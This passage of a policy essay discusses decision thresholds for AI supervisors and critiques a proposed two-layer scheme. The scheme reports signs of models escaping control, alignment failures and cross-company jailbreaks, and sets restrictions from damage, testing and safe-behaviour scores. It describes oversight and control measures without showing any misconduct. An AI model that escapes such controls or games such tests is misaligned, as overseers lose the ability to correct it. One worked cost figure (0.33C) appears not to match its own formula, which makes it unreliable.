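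Setting $C$ and $M$ requires value judgements as well as data, because someone has to weigh possible deaths against delayed benefits. Publishing the ratio of $M$ to $C$ would let the public see that judgement and would make it harder to change quietly when a company is close to the threshold.

### Does uncertainty favour acting early?

People who favour early action point out that the worst cases account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a missed harm has a 90% chance of causing a loss of $5C$ and a 10% chance of causing a loss of $500C$. The average loss is $54.5C$, which lowers the threshold from 17% to about 1.8%. Another reason to act early is that a supervisor can lift a mistaken restriction but can't undo a catastrophe.

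The same reasoning can support restraint in imposing restrictions, because they might also do far more harm than expected. A pause might delay a medical treatment or let a less careful rival take the lead. If there is a 10% chance that a needless restriction does 100 times as much harm as expected, its average harm rises by a factor of 10.9, which raises the threshold back to 17%. Some of the harm is also hard to reverse. Mehta warns that a government could use its powers over AI developers to demand hidden access to their systems or punish a company that had fallen out of favour.

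Uncertainty alone therefore does not favour either side. The choice depends on whether the extreme harms are more plausible than extreme losses from a restriction, and on which mistakes people can correct.

Supervisors' incentives tend to favour waiting. Alessi and Detken think central bankers usually prefer missing a crisis to acting on a noisy signal. Central bankers can ease the damage afterwards with cheap money, while a false alarm brings public anger. Even a successful intervention may look unnecessary, because nobody sees the crisis it prevented. An AI supervisor would face the same blame for a false alarm, but would be much less able to repair the damage after a missed crisis. This is a reason to commit to some responses in advance, even for people who do not think uncertainty favours restriction.

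A cheap investigation can also improve on both acting and waiting. Take a flagged model with a 14% chance of being dangerous, when a missed harm costs $5C$. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of $0.70C$ and restricting it costs $0.86C$. Now suppose an inspection costs $0.1C$, is as accurate as the original test and makes unrelated errors. If the supervisor restricts only when the inspection confirms the alarm, the expected cost is

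$$0.1C + 0.14 \times 0.2 \times 5C + 0.86 \times 0.1C \approx 0.33C$$

The inspection cuts the cost by more than half, provided that the harm does not occur before it ends.

### Matching restrictions to the evidence

Each step of an escalation ladder should have its own threshold, based on the step's extra cost and the extra harm it would prevent. In a hypothetical example, an attack would cause $10 billion of damage.

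| Step | Extra cost if needless | Extra damage prevented | Probability that justifies it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspection and daily reports | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| Freeze on hacking functions | $190 million | $4 billion | 4.5% |
| Suspension of the model | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | 37.5% |

With the two independent tests described earlier, one alarm (3.5%) would justify an inspection and two alarms (57%) would justify suspension. If the tests tended to make the same mistakes, two alarms (21%) would justify only the freeze. Noisy early signals can still be useful on such a ladder, because the first response imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

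Under this approach, supervisors may never get past the first step. Bank supervisors put failing banks on watch lists and then often waited more than a year to act. Each mild response therefore needs a deadline by which the supervisor must escalate, lift the restriction or justify a delay in writing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how an advocacy group's proposed rules might work, sets deadlines for both testers and developers. Government testers get 30 days to examine a model before the developer's staff can use it. When they find hacking ability above the developer's own published threshold, the company has seven days to submit a plan, and internal use stops while it makes repairs. If the testers find nothing within 30 days, the company can go ahead. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would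 let dangerous models through by default. A longer testing period for models with an unresolved alarm would reduce this risk.

Mengesha recommends that organisations share their planned responses before an emergency, including what would trigger action and how they would decide. A supervisor could then discover in advance that two agencies each expected the other to order a shutdown.

Conditions for lifting a restriction should be stricter than those for imposing it. Suppose a developer's true risk score sits exactly at the threshold and each monthly measurement contains random error. If the same threshold were used to impose and lift the restriction, it would switch on or off in about half of all months. If lifting it instead required three consecutive scores at least one standard deviation below the entry threshold, the chance of meeting that condition by luck in any given three months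 would be about 0.4%. But this stricter rule would also keep some harmless models restricted for longer. A developer should be able to shorten the wait by paying for a new independent test, because the purpose is to get better evidence, not to punish.

Supervisors also need to vary their measures so that developers cannot train for a known test. They can keep the danger level fixed and replace the tasks, testing an unchanged older model on each new set to check that the difficulty has not shifted. Changing the danger level itself also makes the rules harder to exploit, but it is riskier because a supervisor could tighten the rules for a company it dislikes or relax them for one it favours.

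### Mehta's two-layer system

Mehta combines many of these ideas in a proposal for models that developers use internally. In the first layer, developers' staff and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities, signs of a model escaping control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would send each report to a group of specialists with a prepared response, such as cutting off network access. Mehta suggests that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and a federal AI testing centre give technical advice. Because neither currently has the power to demand such reports or enforce a response, he would start with a voluntary pilot.

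A clearinghouse could notice patterns that no single developer can see. It would raise an alert if the same kind of jailbreak worked on two companies' models within a reporting period, or if several companies crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. Reviewers looking at each model separately could treat these as unrelated minor events.

The second layer sets restrictions using three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

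$$E = F \times A \times R$$

Here $F$ is training compute, $A$ is the model's autonomy, and $R$ is its reach into other systems. Both $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. The second measure is the number of testing hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access. The third is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

In Mehta's example, an invented research agent has used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in training. His best estimates of autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, but the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so he uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25:

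$$E = 3 \times 10^{26} \times 0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{25}$$

| Measure | Result | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible damage, in weighted operations | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | Strictest tier from $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer would have to isolate the agent's network, stop it from changing software that other systems use, and admit independent testers. It could not give the agent more users or tools until the testers had finished. The best estimates would have given a score of $3.15 \times 10^{25}$, below the strictest tier, so the developer faces these restrictions because it withheld information. Disclosing only the agent's autonomy would not move it out of that tier, because with autonomy fixed at 0.70 the upper estimate of reach still gives $5.25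 \times 10^{25}$. Showing that its reach is only 0.15 would be enough, because the score then falls to about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ even at the upper estimate of autonomy.

Weighting testing hours gives developers a reason to let outsiders test their models. Testers had spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but most were the developer's own staff, whose hours are counted at only 30%. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the staff would need about 1,373 more hours, while a fully independent institute with full access would need 412. Either group could meet the requirement without finding anything, so testing hours are a better guide to how uncertain the other results are than to whether the model is safe.

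A more serious flaw is that autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry leader. If the industry's most autonomous model became twice as autonomous and the invented agent stayed the same, the agent's upper autonomy estimate would fall from 0.85 to 0.425, and its damage score from $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{25}$. The agent would leave the strictest tier even though it was as dangerous as before. A fixed scale, with new levels added at the top, would avoid this problem, though Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry.

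He would also tighten requirements across the industry when a Capability Surge Index rose quickly. The index, modelled on the credit gap, would combine growth in the leading developers' damage scores with danger thresholds crossed and progress on standard tests. Officials would have to respond publicly but could choose what to do. European authorities had similar discretion when they departed from the credit-gap formula.

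Requirements would relax when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government. Supervisors could reasonably ask for less frequent reports during a slowdown, but a model that needed an isolated network beforehand would still need one, because slower progress does not make existing models less capable.

Mehta describes his thresholds as illustrative and does not derive them from the consequences of missed and false alarms. Because a poor result on either testing hours or consistency is enough to raise the requirements, the combined rule could be triggered very easily. If each of the three measures wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models and their errors were unrelated, 27% of harmless models would receive at least one flag. That rate might be acceptable if a flag led to extra testing, but expensive if it led to a freeze on new users. Mehta acknowledges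 the objection that his numbers are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance.

He proposes testing the system with exercises that simulate, for example, a theft by an employee or a sudden jump in ability at several companies. These would show how long officials take to recognise a danger and to act, two of the delays that reduce usable lead time. Organisers could also measure false alarms by including harmless cases that resemble dangerous ones. But they would choose the proportion of dangerous cases themselves, so the exercises could not supply the missing base rate.
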